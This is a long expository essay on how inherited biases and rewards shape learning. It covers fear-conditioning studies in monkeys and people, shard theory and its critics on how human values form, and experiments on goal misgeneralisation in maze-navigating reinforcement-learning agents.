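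The frightened model monkey in these videos acts as a negative reward. Outside the laboratory, a model usually reacts more strongly to some objects than to others, so an observer's weak fear of flowers might only reflect the model's weak reaction. Editing made the reaction identical for every object, and none of the observers had seen a snake, crocodile, flower or rabbit before. The difference in what they learned must therefore come from how they processed the objects. The cause could be their perception, their learning rule, or an inherited connection that has no effect until they see another monkey's fear.

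Cook and Mineka also tested whether monkeys find flowers hard to learn about. When flowers or toy snakes signalled food, monkeys learned about both at similar rates. As with Garcia and Koelling's rats, a single saliency for each cue can't explain both the fear and the food results. The comparison is weaker than the one in rats, though, because the food task was a complex discrimination problem and the fear task only required watching.

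The psychologist Graham Davey objected in 1995 that all the fear in the videos was originally a reaction to snakes. If rhesus monkeys have a distinct alarm for snakes, as vervet monkeys do for several predators, the observers might not learn to fear a flower from seeing that alarm paired with it. Öhman and Mineka reply that nobody has found such alarms in rhesus monkeys, and that a built-in link between a particular alarm and snakes would support an evolutionary account anyway. The observers also learned to fear a crocodile from the same recorded reactions.

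The evolutionary explanation is less well supported than the behaviour it is meant to explain. Cook and Mineka concede that there is little direct evidence that snakes were a major threat to rhesus monkeys, and even less that crocodiles were. They also tested only two pairs of objects, which is limited evidence for a general conclusion about ancestral dangers.

### Pictures and electric shocks

Experimenters can't ethically give people a phobia, so they induce milder fears. From the mid-1970s, Arne Öhman and colleagues in Sweden showed volunteers pictures followed by an electric shock that was uncomfortable but not painful. They measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Some volunteers saw pictures of snakes or spiders, and others saw neutral things such as flowers, mushrooms or houses.

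In an experiment published in 1975, volunteers saw a picture paired with one or five shocks, then saw it ten more times without any. The response to a snake or spider persisted through these ten trials after a single shock, while the response to a neutral picture did not persist even after five. Volunteers who received the same shocks at times unrelated to the pictures did not show the lasting response, so general nervousness could not explain it.

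The next design, from 1976, became standard. Each volunteer saw two pictures of the same kind, such as a snake and a spider, and a shock followed only one of them. The difference between the volunteer's responses to the two pictures measured learning. This difference appeared equally fast for frightening and neutral pictures, but it lasted longer for snakes and spiders once the shocks stopped. The experiments supported Seligman's claim about extinction but not his claim about speed. Öhman and Mineka suggest that everyone may have learned too quickly for a difference in speed to show.

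When Öhman's group also replaced the shock with a signal to react as quickly as possible, the pattern reversed, and responses to flowers and mushrooms lasted longer than those to snakes and spiders. Critics pointed out that volunteers had shown little sign of learning while the group was still giving the signal, which makes the reversal harder to interpret.

Adults have heard stories about snakes all their lives, which could affect their responses, so several researchers compared snakes with modern dangers. In one experiment, responses to electrical outlets faded faster than responses to snakes and spiders, and in another, responses to guns faded faster than responses to snakes. In a third, a gun pointed at the viewer and followed by a loud noise produced learning as strong as a snake followed by a shock. Öhman and Mineka doubt that this result reflects learning, because volunteers reacted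 strongly to the pointed gun before any noise and kept doing so even when the noise followed only guns that pointed sideways.

### What later studies found

In 2018, Åhs and colleagues systematically reviewed experiments on whether responses to snakes and spiders resist extinction. They found a statistically significant effect in only 10 of 27 tests and concluded that the effect replicates poorly. In *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, Del Giudice rechecked the original papers and found that one study had never tested the hypothesis and another should have counted as a success, which changed the total to 11 of 26.

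Del Giudice's table lists eight tests published between 1975 and 1981, all by Öhman and collaborators, and all eight were significant. Only three of the 18 later tests were significant.

Selective publication could produce such a decline, and so could a real effect that most studies were too small to detect. To separate the two, Del Giudice looked at the significant results alone. If there were no effect and researchers had published only their lucky results, p-values just under the 0.05 threshold should be as common as very low ones. But six of the eleven were 0.003 or lower, which suggests that the effect is real, though probably small. Del Giudice estimates that it accounts for about 3.5% of the relevant variation in responses, or 1.2% without the studies by Öhman's group. The median study had 54 people, but reliably detecting an effect of the smaller size would take between 100 and 230,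 depending on how consistent each person's responses are.

Researchers also disagree about which studies count as successes. Öhman and Mineka listed *Greater Resistance to Extinction of Electrodermal Responses Conditioned to Potentially Phobic CSs* (1986), by Dawson, Schell and Banis, among the studies that confirmed the effect in other laboratories. Del Giudice reports a p-value of 0.08 for its key comparison, so the review counted it as a failure. Del Giudice recommends a large study with a plan registered in advance, which would avoid this problem.

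### Attention, expression and expectation

Heyes, Chater and Dwyer (2020), in *Sinking In*, argue that evolution changed what people notice but not how they learn. Similarly, they think evolution changed how rats express learned taste aversions, not how they learn them. Threatening objects of all kinds attract attention, but on this account snakes do so without any learning. Infants aged six to nine months show a larger drop in heart rate when watching snakes than when watching elephants, a sign of interest rather than fear. The evidence is weaker for spiders. *Do Spiders Ride on the Fear of Scorpions?* describes a study in which 53% of people noticed and identified an unexpected spider and only 10% a housefly, but it calls the findings on spiders mixed overall.

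Another possibility is that people learn about snakes and flowers equally well but express more fear of snakes whenever they feel threatened. Lovibond and colleagues (1993), in *Resistance to Extinction of Fear-Relevant Stimuli*, call this selective sensitisation. In their test, as Heyes and colleagues describe it, people first learned about single pictures. Some learned that a shock followed a snake and not a mushroom, and others learned the reverse. Everyone also learned about two neutral pictures, such as a mountain and a flower, only one of which was followed by a shock. The experimenters then showed the pictures in pairs.

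If people learn better about snakes, the snake and mushroom together should produce a stronger response than the neutral pair only in those who had received shocks after the snake. The response was stronger in both groups, including people who had learned that the snake was safe. Heyes and colleagues attribute this to attention, and Lovibond and colleagues to sensitisation. The two are hard to distinguish by skin conductance, which rises with both interest and fear. Either way, researchers who looked only at the size of the response would have overestimated how much people had learned about snakes from the shocks.

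Neither explanation fits the monkey results as well as it fits the human ones. If seeing a frightened monkey just brought out a latent fear of reptiles, the monkeys that watched another monkey fear the rabbit should also have feared the crocodile, which appeared in the same videos. If snakes just attracted more attention than flowers, monkeys should also have learned about snakes faster when the reward was food. An attention bias that operates only in frightening situations could still explain the results, but it would be hard to distinguish from a bias in learning what to fear.

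Davey's own explanation was that people expect snakes to be followed by something bad, partly because of what their culture has taught them. Tomarken, Mineka and Cook found such expectations in a 1989 experiment, in which they showed people 72 pictures and followed each at random with a shock, a tone or nothing. People already afraid of snakes or spiders greatly overestimated how often shocks had followed pictures of those animals, while the others showed only a slight, non-significant tendency to do so. The results don't show where the expectations come from. Culture could account for much of the human data, but it can't explain why monkeys that had never seen a snake learned to fear a toy one.

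### Which of Seligman's claims survive

The claim about reasoning has fared worst. Luck, Patterson and Lipp (2020), in *"Prepared" fear or socio-cultural learning?*, taught people to associate pictures with an unpleasant outcome, then told them the outcome would not happen again. In the first experiment, this instruction removed the response to pointed guns. The second found inconclusive signs that a response to snakes and spiders survived. The third compared the two directly and found that the instruction reduced both responses by similar amounts. Luck and colleagues take this as support for a cultural explanation. The results do not rule out an inherited bias that speeds up learning, because a fear that people learn easily may still weaken when they get new information. The results also do not show that reasoning cures phobias, which are much stronger than any response these experiments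 produced.

In people, a learned fear of snakes may still be slightly more resistant to extinction than other learned fears. The monkey experiments can't test this, because the monkeys never learned to fear flowers, which left no other fear to compare with their fear of snakes. Evidence from outside the laboratory gives some reason to doubt that the effect is strong. *Fear inoculation among snake experts* found that people who had dealt with snakes more were less afraid of them, and that even those who had been bitten reported less fear. However, people who fear snakes may avoid working with them.

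The claim about fast learning has the best support, but mainly in monkeys. The monkeys learned to fear toy snakes and a toy crocodile by watching another monkey react with fear, but they learned almost no fear of flowers or a toy rabbit from the same reaction. Experiments on people have rarely found that they learn to fear snakes faster than neutral objects.

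## Human values: reward signals or the structure of the brain

The eye can pick out a snake by its shape, but people also come to value things with no fixed look, taste or sound, such as honesty, money and the welfare of strangers. In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who were studying how AI systems acquire goals, proposed shard theory to explain how such values could grow out of a few simple rewards. On their account, people inherit the rewards and a powerful ability to learn, then develop most of their values through experience. Critics reply that the inherited structure of the brain has more influence on what people value.

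### A baby learns to value juice

Shard theory makes three assumptions about the brain. First, the cortex, the outer layer that handles most complex thought, begins with largely random local connections, although genes may lay out its large-scale wiring. Second, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and corrects its errors, gradually building a model of the world. Third, inherited circuits deep in the brain produce rewards, and each reward strengthens whatever brain activity led to it.

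Pope and Turner define a "value" as any situation-dependent influence on decisions, so a liking for doughnuts counts. A shard is a group of such influences that developed from similar rewards. Their main example is a baby with an inherited circuit that produces a reward when the baby is hungry and tastes sugar.

1. The baby happens to grab a pouch of juice and drink. The reward strengthens the activity behind those movements, so the baby becomes more likely to reach for a pouch it can see. So far this is only a reflex.
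2. Meanwhile the baby has built a rough model of the room, which includes things that are out of sight. One day the juice is behind the baby, who happens to turn round. The sight of the pouch triggers the reflex, the baby drinks, and the reward strengthens turning round when there is juice behind.
3. The baby's model also predicts the effects of its own movements. Choosing a movement because it should bring the juice into view leads to reward as well, so the baby starts to plan.
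4. Other rewards have built other shards in the same way, perhaps around friendly adults. When two shards favour different actions, the baby's choice depends on how strongly the situation activates each one.

The baby now steers towards juice but not towards the reward itself, because the thought "this will set off my reward circuit" played no part in getting the juice, so the reward never strengthened that thought. Pope and Turner infer that an adult who likes juice would refuse a wire in the brain that stimulates the circuit directly, because the wire would lead them to drink less juice. This applies Turner's claim that "reward is not the optimization target". Pope and Turner accept that people can also come to value pleasure for its own sake.

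Pope and Turner also claim that a shard is strongest in situations like those that formed it. Most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few would send the same amount of money to save a child far away. They argue that this is because most of the rewards for helping came face to face. The two-weight learner behaves similarly. Suppose seeing a child in trouble is a cue of strength 1, knowing about the child is a cue of strength 0.5, and both were present at every reward. A child in view then produces the full response of 1, while knowledge alone produces 0.2.

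Explanations like this are easy to come up with after the fact. Pope and Turner answer that the theory does rule some things out. For example, it doesn't predict that tall sunflowers would make people timid, since no plausible history of rewards would have that effect. Ruling out something so unlikely is a low bar for a theory. They also mention a pigeon experiment whose results seem to contradict their account of the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of persisting with something because one has already invested in it.

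The larger gap is in explaining the rewards. A circuit that responds to smiles could start a child off caring about other people. But someone who regrets sending a drunken text message also seems to receive a negative reward, and no inherited circuit can recognise an embarrassing text. Pope and Turner say they don't yet understand what produces this reward.

### Can genes point to a learned idea?

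Turner built a general argument from this difficulty in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose engineers want an AI system that values trees. The system will learn some concept of a tree, but before training nobody knows which parts of the network will represent it, so the engineers can't write code in advance that reads off the system's estimate of how many trees there are. Turner argues that the same obstacle limits what genes can do. People learn the idea of death, and the neurons that represent it differ from brain to brain, so genes can't specify a circuit that connects those particular neurons to fear. They also can't specify one that fires when someone thinks about family, notices a sunk cost or believes that another person has higher status.

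Sense organs are different because their nerve cells grow in predictable places. Turner's example is an inherited detector for cute faces that takes input from the retina and triggers a reward.

Learned ideas might also end up in predictable places if everyone's brain learns edges first, then shapes, then people, and stores each at a similar distance from the last. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind have a very different layout. An inherited circuit wired to detect the idea of a person in the usual place would miss it in a blind person, yet blind people care about others. This is evidence against any single circuit that everybody needs, but not against several routes to the same value. Turner puts the chance that genes have direct access to several mental events of this kind at 3%.

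The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that the same reasoning would prove that genes can't build a heart or a spine. Genes only have to build a heart, not locate a finished one, and selection then favours the versions that work. Pope replies that the argument is about how an inherited circuit can connect to something the brain learns later, and leaves open what selection can achieve by other means. The heart is a poor comparison on this point, because it forms in the same place in nearly every embryo, while small children have no idea of death. Still, Miller is right that selection can make animals good at avoiding death without a circuit for the idea of death, because fears of particular dangers would be enough.

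A later review posted under Turner's essay raises a stronger objection. Circuits that control the body evolved long before the cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting their signals. Learning could therefore connect an idea that matters for survival to these older circuits. For example, merely picturing a dangerous-looking person with a weapon triggers a bodily fear response. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the mechanism extends to abstract ideas. If it does, Turner's narrow conclusion still holds, because genes still don't specify which neurons represent death. But it would no longer follow that inherited machinery has only a weak influence on abstract values.

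### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has the most detailed proposal for how such attachments form. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the amygdala and the striatum. Its learning rules and layout are inherited, but its output is useless at birth. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains inherited reactions and sends the Learning Subsystem rewards and other training signals.

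Each subsystem does its own sensory processing. A dark shape expanding overhead is often a diving bird of prey, and mice have a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes and triggers running. The visual cortex might learn to recognise the same pattern, but nobody could predict which of its neurons would do so. Byrnes concludes that the inherited reaction needs its own simpler visual system, and that a similar arrangement could support a human fear of heights or snakes.

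The magazine Asterisk describes how Byrnes connects these simple reactions to learned ideas. Suppose a junior scientist feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a senior one. The Steering Subsystem has no representation of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that the Learning Subsystem contains hundreds or thousands of circuits called Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as goosebumps, crying or flight. At first an assessor receives input from many neurons. Connections from neurons that help it predict the signal survive and the others weaken, much as the Rescorla-Wagner rule gives credit to predictive cues. If thoughts of a certain kind regularly come before an inherited reaction, the assessor learns to respond to those thoughts, and its output can then help trigger the reaction.

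In one of his best-developed cases, Byrnes suggests that an inherited circuit in the hypothalamus might produce laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is otherwise safe, as when someone tickles a baby. As the child grows up, the assessor for laughter could learn to respond to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, including jokes.

Some evidence fits this picture. Asterisk cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would expect most species-specific detail to have evolved. Young songbirds also have an internal standard for reward, as their dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches a song they remember from an older bird. This feedback fades when they sing to a mate. But nobody has identified the circuits behind most human social rewards, and the details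 of Thought Assessors remain unconfirmed.

Pope and Turner drew heavily on Byrnes's work for shard theory, and all three agree that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch and that inherited rewards shape what people want. They disagree about how complex the inherited reward circuits are. Pope and Turner call them crude. Byrnes, in a comment on Miller's essay, calls them intricate and guesses that describing them would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants.

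Byrnes's account and shard theory also differ in how an inherited signal can affect behaviour. Rats deprived of salt are drawn to a cue that predicts extremely salty water, even if that water has always disgusted them. No past reward could have built this attraction. Byrnes's account can explain it if an assessor has learned that the cue predicts salt and the Steering Subsystem makes salt attractive whenever the body lacks it. A version of shard theory in which only past rewards build values cannot explain it.

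Even an elaborate set of rewards could not by itself explain what Garcia and Koelling's rats learned. Illness and shock may well produce different signals, but each came after the same taste, light and noise, so something must have directed the illness signal mainly towards taste and the shock signal mainly towards the other cues. Byrnes allows for this, since steering signals go to particular parts of the Learning Subsystem, but that routing is part of the brain's architecture. The monkeys raise a similar problem, because at first they reached over toy snakes without hesitation. If they had inherited a snake detector, it must have affected what they learned when another monkey was afraid, rather than simply causing fear.

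### What the heritability of values can show

Miller's main objection to shard theory rests on twin studies. *The heritability of human values* cites a 2015 analysis of 2,748 papers, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability was 0.49. Growing up in the same family usually made little difference. Miller lists political, religious and moral values among the heritable traits. Heritability also tends to rise with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller thinks shard theory implies that heritability should fall with age, because genes would set up a few rewards before birth and experience would shape values from then on. Brain scans also show genetic influences throughout the cortex, which seems to conflict with the idea that the cortex starts out random.

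Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that is due to genetic variation. To estimate it, researchers compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary. Let $A$ be the genetic share of the variation, $C$ the share due to growing up in the same family, and $E$ everything else, including measurement error. The correlations between twins are then

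$$r_{\text{identical}} = A + C, \qquad r_{\text{fraternal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}A + C$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$A = 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

If identical twins correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.25, $A$ is 0.5, $C$ is 0 and $E$ is 0.5. Byrnes, in *Heritability* (2025), gives roughly these figures as typical of adult traits in developed countries. The method assumes, among other things, that the effects of genes add up, and that parents don't treat identical twins more alike because they know the twins are identical. Studies of families in which the parents were wrong about their twins' type broadly support the second assumption.

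As Moore and Shenk (2016) stress, the result describes differences between people, not the causes of a trait within one person. Genes build arms, but the number of arms is hardly heritable, because most of the variation comes from accidents. By the same logic, a value that every human inherits would barely show up in a twin study.

A high heritability estimate also doesn't show how the genes have their effect. Byrnes repeats an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, about a society that starves, bullies and excludes children with red hair. Genes for red hair would be linked to low test scores there, although they do nothing to the brain. Genes could affect values indirectly too. Someone who inherits a small, weak body has more reason to fear aggressive people, and may become more cautious as a result.

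Heritable values are compatible with a cortex that learns from scratch. Pope replies that genes probably explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, values included, and that shard theory concerns the mechanism and doesn't predict a particular level of heritability. Byrnes argues in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* that inherited rewards are a major reason why adult personalities are heritable. A person who finds defiant thoughts rewarding may have them thousands of times a day, while a parent can praise obedience only occasionally, and only when it shows. Byrnes suggests that heritability rises with age because, as people leave home, change jobs and meet new friends, they try more ways of living and settle into those that suit their inherited rewards.

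In a comment on Miller's essay, Byrnes addresses the brain scans by pointing to the word "locally" in the claim that the cortex starts out locally random. Before training, an image-recognition network has random individual weights but a detailed layout, in which each layer connects to the next and neighbouring pixels are processed together. Genes could likewise determine which regions of the cortex connect, and so what each region learns easily, without supplying what it learns.

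This last reply saves shard theory but makes it less simple. If genes affect what each region learns easily, people inherit learning biases as well as rewards. Twin studies can't distinguish the two, because a gene that made company more rewarding and a gene that made faces easier to learn about could each make identical twins equally alike in how sociable they are.

### Why species value different things

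A common argument for the importance of brain structure compares people with dogs. Dogs and humans have most of the same brain parts, but a dog brought up in a human family still won't care about winning an argument. Critics cite this as evidence against one summary of shard theory, which held that values depend heavily on the order of a learner's experiences and relatively little on its architecture.

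Defenders answer that the dog does not really have a human upbringing. It has a tail, a far better nose and different inherited rewards for food, so it has different experiences even in the same house. Byrnes likewise thinks humans and squirrels learn different things mainly because their Steering Subsystems reward different things, such as high status for humans and burying nuts for squirrels. Broadly similar learning machinery could produce both results, just as a single learning program can master either chess or Go.

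The comparison therefore can't settle the question, because species differ in rewards, bodies, surroundings and brains all at once. The learning machinery also varies in size. Byrnes reports that the telencephalon, which includes the cortex, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs.

A dog's brain given a human body and human rewards, though, would probably never learn to talk, so it would never experience the rewards that follow a persuasive speech. Defenders of shard theory accept this, but say that the brain has then affected values only by limiting what the animal can do. They compare this to deafness, which they say should affect a person's values in the same way whether the cause lies in the ear or in the brain.

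This distinction is reasonable, but it narrows the original claim. Values would be independent of architecture only among learners with the same abilities and rewards. It also leaves out the cases that matter most here, where two learners can perceive and learn about the same two cues but each favours a different one.

### Values in the way a person divides up the options

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that some of what a person values comes in before any reward is attached. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she keeps meat and dairy apart. But she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch, and she still divides her days at sunset.

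In reinforcement learning, such a division is a state space, meaning the set of situations and options that the learner treats as distinct. Aronowitz uses a standard method, Q-learning, to show why it matters. The learner keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$, and after every step it updates

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

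where $s'$ is the next situation, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $R$ and $\gamma$ are the reward and the discount, as before. The reward is tied only to a moment in time. The learner can't credit it to anything until it has some way of dividing the world into situations and actions.

A made-up menu shows how the division can change a choice. The numbers are how much Masha would enjoy each dish.

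| | Spicy | Mild | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Dairy | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 7 | 4 | |

Suppose a diner picks the category with the higher average reward and then the best dish in it. If she asks "meat or dairy?", she chooses meat and gets a dish worth 6. If she asks "spicy or mild?", she chooses spicy and gets a dairy dish worth 8. Each dish has the same reward in both cases. A learner with enough time to compare every dish would order the one worth 8 whichever question it started from, and Aronowitz accepts that her argument does not apply to ideal agents.

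A defender of reward could say that the division merely reflects what the agent values, and Aronowitz agrees that this is true of some agents. An engineer building a robot to escape from hedge mazes could fix the reward first, and then choose the map of the maze that best balanced good plans against the computation needed to make them. Anyone who knew the reward and the mazes could work out the map. Human divisions have other sources. French tends to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, while German often uses one verb for the whole movement. When French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began, the French speakers were more likely to mark a change of direction. Masha's divisions come from her past and conflict with what she now finds rewarding, so Aronowitz concludes that they are part of what she values. On this view Masha is ambivalent,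 and could reasonably resolve the conflict by changing either her divisions or what she finds rewarding.

The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. How people divide up their options clearly affects what they do, and current rewards don't fully explain it. But Masha's question doesn't by itself favour meat or dairy. If the mild dairy dish were worth 6 instead of 2, she would ask the same question and choose dairy. The old rule would have more effect on a cheeseburger, which fits neither category and so may never occur to her.

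Putting a cheeseburger in front of her would test this. If she eats it happily, the way she divided up her options was restricting which ones came to mind, and she had no remaining aversion to mixing meat and milk. If she still avoids it even though she expects to enjoy it, some of the old value has survived, but it could be an ordinary learned aversion. Aronowitz says she found no experiments on whether abandoned values persist in the way people divide up their options.

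Aronowitz's argument does imply another way for brain structure to matter. Rewards can only shape preferences between things that the learner distinguishes. An agent trained on grey Atari frames, for example, can't come to prefer red. If people inherited different tendencies in how they divide up the world, two people with the same rewards could acquire different values. Most of Aronowitz's examples come from language, culture and personal history, so they are better evidence that these divisions matter than that people inherit them.

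### The evidence that would settle it

Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that people inherit reward signals and some of their brain wiring, and that they also learn a great deal. The disagreement is about whether brain structure affects values in ways that rewards and experience don't explain. The decisive evidence would be an inherited difference in the brain that changes what an animal comes to value while its responses to reward and its experience stay the same.

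Both conditions are hard to meet. An experimenter would have to show that the two groups of animals react equally strongly to the outcome, for example by measuring how much sugar water they drink and how their dopamine neurons respond to it. The experimenter would also have to control what the animals encounter, as Cook and Mineka did with edited videos, because animals with different values soon seek out different experiences. The final test would present the cues separately. If the groups still preferred different cues, reward could not explain the difference. If the difference disappeared once their reactions to the outcome matched, shard theory's emphasis on reward would look right.

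The fly experiment comes closest to separating the effects of reward signals from those of brain structure. A stronger reaction to quinine would have improved learning about both smells and colours, but selecting flies for learning about smells improved that learning and weakened learning about colours. This is still very different from showing how people come to value honesty or friendship. Studies of human genes are unlikely to show that soon because, as Miller notes, each gene influences many traits and people choose much of their own surroundings. With artificial agents, researchers can give two different networks the same rewards and the same recorded experience and see what each one pursues.

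## Maze agents: colour, shape and position as learned goals

Simulated mazes suit this kind of comparison because the experimenter controls the reward, knows everything the agent has seen, and can train hundreds of agents from scratch. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in agents controlled by neural networks, using mazes and similar games.

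In one experiment, an agent earned a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which appeared at a random place in each maze. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the colour and the shape of its old goal. It went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 tests, not counting mazes where the only way to the gem led over the red line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to test whether agents prefer colour because it is easier to learn than shape, and traced much of the preference to a different cause. The ease-of-learning explanation is plausible because every pixel of a yellow object is yellow, while a network can only work out a shape by comparing pixels.

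### What the agents could see

The original game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 mazes, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that this made the line disappear completely about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. So in many of the original tests, the agent may have gone to the gem because it was the only object in view.

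They built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends, pure colours and objects that stayed visible. The first agent they trained in it still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. A training run now took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could repeat it many times, changing only the random seed. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in a run, which here were the network's initial weights and the mazes it trained on.

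They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line and tested each one in 1,000 new mazes. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line, but others still chose the gem.

The difference comes from how the network receives colour. A picture reaches it as three separate grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of full red and full green, so a yellow line shows up in two of the grids. An agent can find the line by using either grid alone, and it earns the same reward either way. On a black background, the choice of grid determines which test objects the agent can detect:

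| The agent relies on | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red grid | detects both | detects only the gem |
| Green grid | detects only the gem | detects both |

An agent that relies on the green grid would therefore go to the yellow gem instead of the red line even if it cared only about shape, because the red line doesn't appear in that grid.

To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that favoured the green line also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, as the explanation predicts. Preference for the green line accounted for 56% of the variation in preference for the gem.

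One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well as colour. Another 100 agents were trained to reach a red line, which appears only in the red grid. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected these agents to follow shape, because a yellow line and a red gem are equally bright in that grid. But about half chose the red gem, and the researchers don't know why. In other tests the same agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they treated those lines as walls. They might avoid a yellow line for the same reason, because yellow contains green.

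Bias enters here in two of the three possible places. The architecture splits colour into separate grids, which makes several solutions available, and the seed influences which one an agent learns. The seed changed both the starting weights and the training mazes, so either could explain its effect. An experimenter who trained one agent and found that it "prefers yellow" could get a different result by training again with a different seed.

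Some learned preferences are rare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating competently. They found it by searching a large table of results for oddities, so it isn't surprising that they found one. But they measured each preference over 1,000 mazes, far too many for a strong preference to be a fluke of testing. If the true rate is one in 512, a researcher who trains ten agents has about a 2% chance of seeing such an agent, and would need to train around 1,500 for a 95% chance.

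### Training on one goal and then another

Most agents in these experiments had only one goal in training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked what happens when an agent learns a second goal after the first, and tried to predict the result from the training history alone.

Brown and Young first trained 12 agents, each with a different object as its goal. The objects were crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings in black, red or blue. In each maze, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Brown and Young then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, using each of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 two-stage agents. (They left out blue because red and blue each fill one grid, so blue should behave like red.) They trained another 190 agents in mazes that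 also contained a distractor, a second object that earned no reward, bringing the total to 298.

The tests added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps.

Training had never required the agents to choose between two rewarding objects, so their choices in these tests could have been haphazard. To check, Brown and Young used the Elo system, which ranks chess players, to give every object a score for each agent. The difference between two scores predicts how often the agent will choose one object over the other. For example, if an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should choose A over C 88% of the time. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs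 and used them to predict the rest. With near-ties excluded, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often 89.73% of the time. So the agents' preferences were mostly consistent, even among objects they had never seen. These predictions used only the agent's other choices, not information about its training.

The scores revealed three patterns.

The first concerns saliency. An agent trained on a red cross came to favour crosses of any colour much more than red objects of any shape. An agent trained on a red diamond instead favoured red objects of any shape and had only a weak preference for diamonds. On average, shape had more influence than colour. Of the individual shapes and colours, crosses had the most influence and black the least, probably because the maze walls were black too.

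Early values also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds at the end of training, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. Two-stage agents generally kept their early values in this way. The second stage did not penalise those values, because the agent never encountered a blue diamond there.

Finally, existing values blocked new ones. When an agent trained on a red diamond moved on to a red cross, it came to value red even more and crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Red already led it to the new goal, so it had little reason to learn to value the cross shape. The order of training therefore made little difference unless the two goals shared a feature.

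### A model of how the values form

Brown and Young built a model that reproduces these patterns with far fewer numbers than the 4.8 million weights in each network. They call the method latent policy gradients. It describes an object by a list $\phi$ with one entry for each colour and shape, which is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 otherwise. The agent's state is a list of ten hidden numbers, $w$, and a fixed table $S$, the saliency matrix, links these to the features. The value of an object to the agent is

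$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

and the chance that the agent reaches the object, when there is nothing else in the maze, is $e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$. A value of 0 gives an even chance, and higher values give better ones.

The model then imitates training. It adjusts $w$ in small steps to make reaching the goal more likely, with a bonus for keeping some randomness. For a goal with features $\phi$, each step is proportional to

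$$(1 - \tau v)\, p\,(1-p)\; S^{T}\phi$$

where $p$ is the chance of reaching the goal and $\tau$ is the size of the bonus. Every step points in the same direction, $S^{T}\phi$, and the steps shrink to nothing when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. Training thus moves $w$ in a straight line until the goal is valuable enough. A second stage starts from wherever the first one ended and moves in a new direction.

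A case with two features, red and cross, shows how the credit divides. Let $\tau$ be 1 and let the saliency matrix be

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The goal is a red cross, so $\phi = (1, 1)$. Starting from zero, $w$ moves in the direction $S^{T}\phi = (1, 2)$ until the goal is worth 1, at $w = (0.2, 0.4)$. Multiplying by $S$ again gives values of 0.2 for red and 0.8 for cross, the same four-to-one split as in the first two-cue example. An agent with these values would choose a blue cross over a red ring.

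If earlier training has given red a value of 0.5, the red cross starts 0.5 short of its target. Training divides this shortfall in the same proportions, adding 0.1 to red and 0.4 to cross, so the cross shape ends up with half the value it would otherwise have had. This is the blocking effect, and it arises for the same reason as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which Brown and Young cite as an inspiration.

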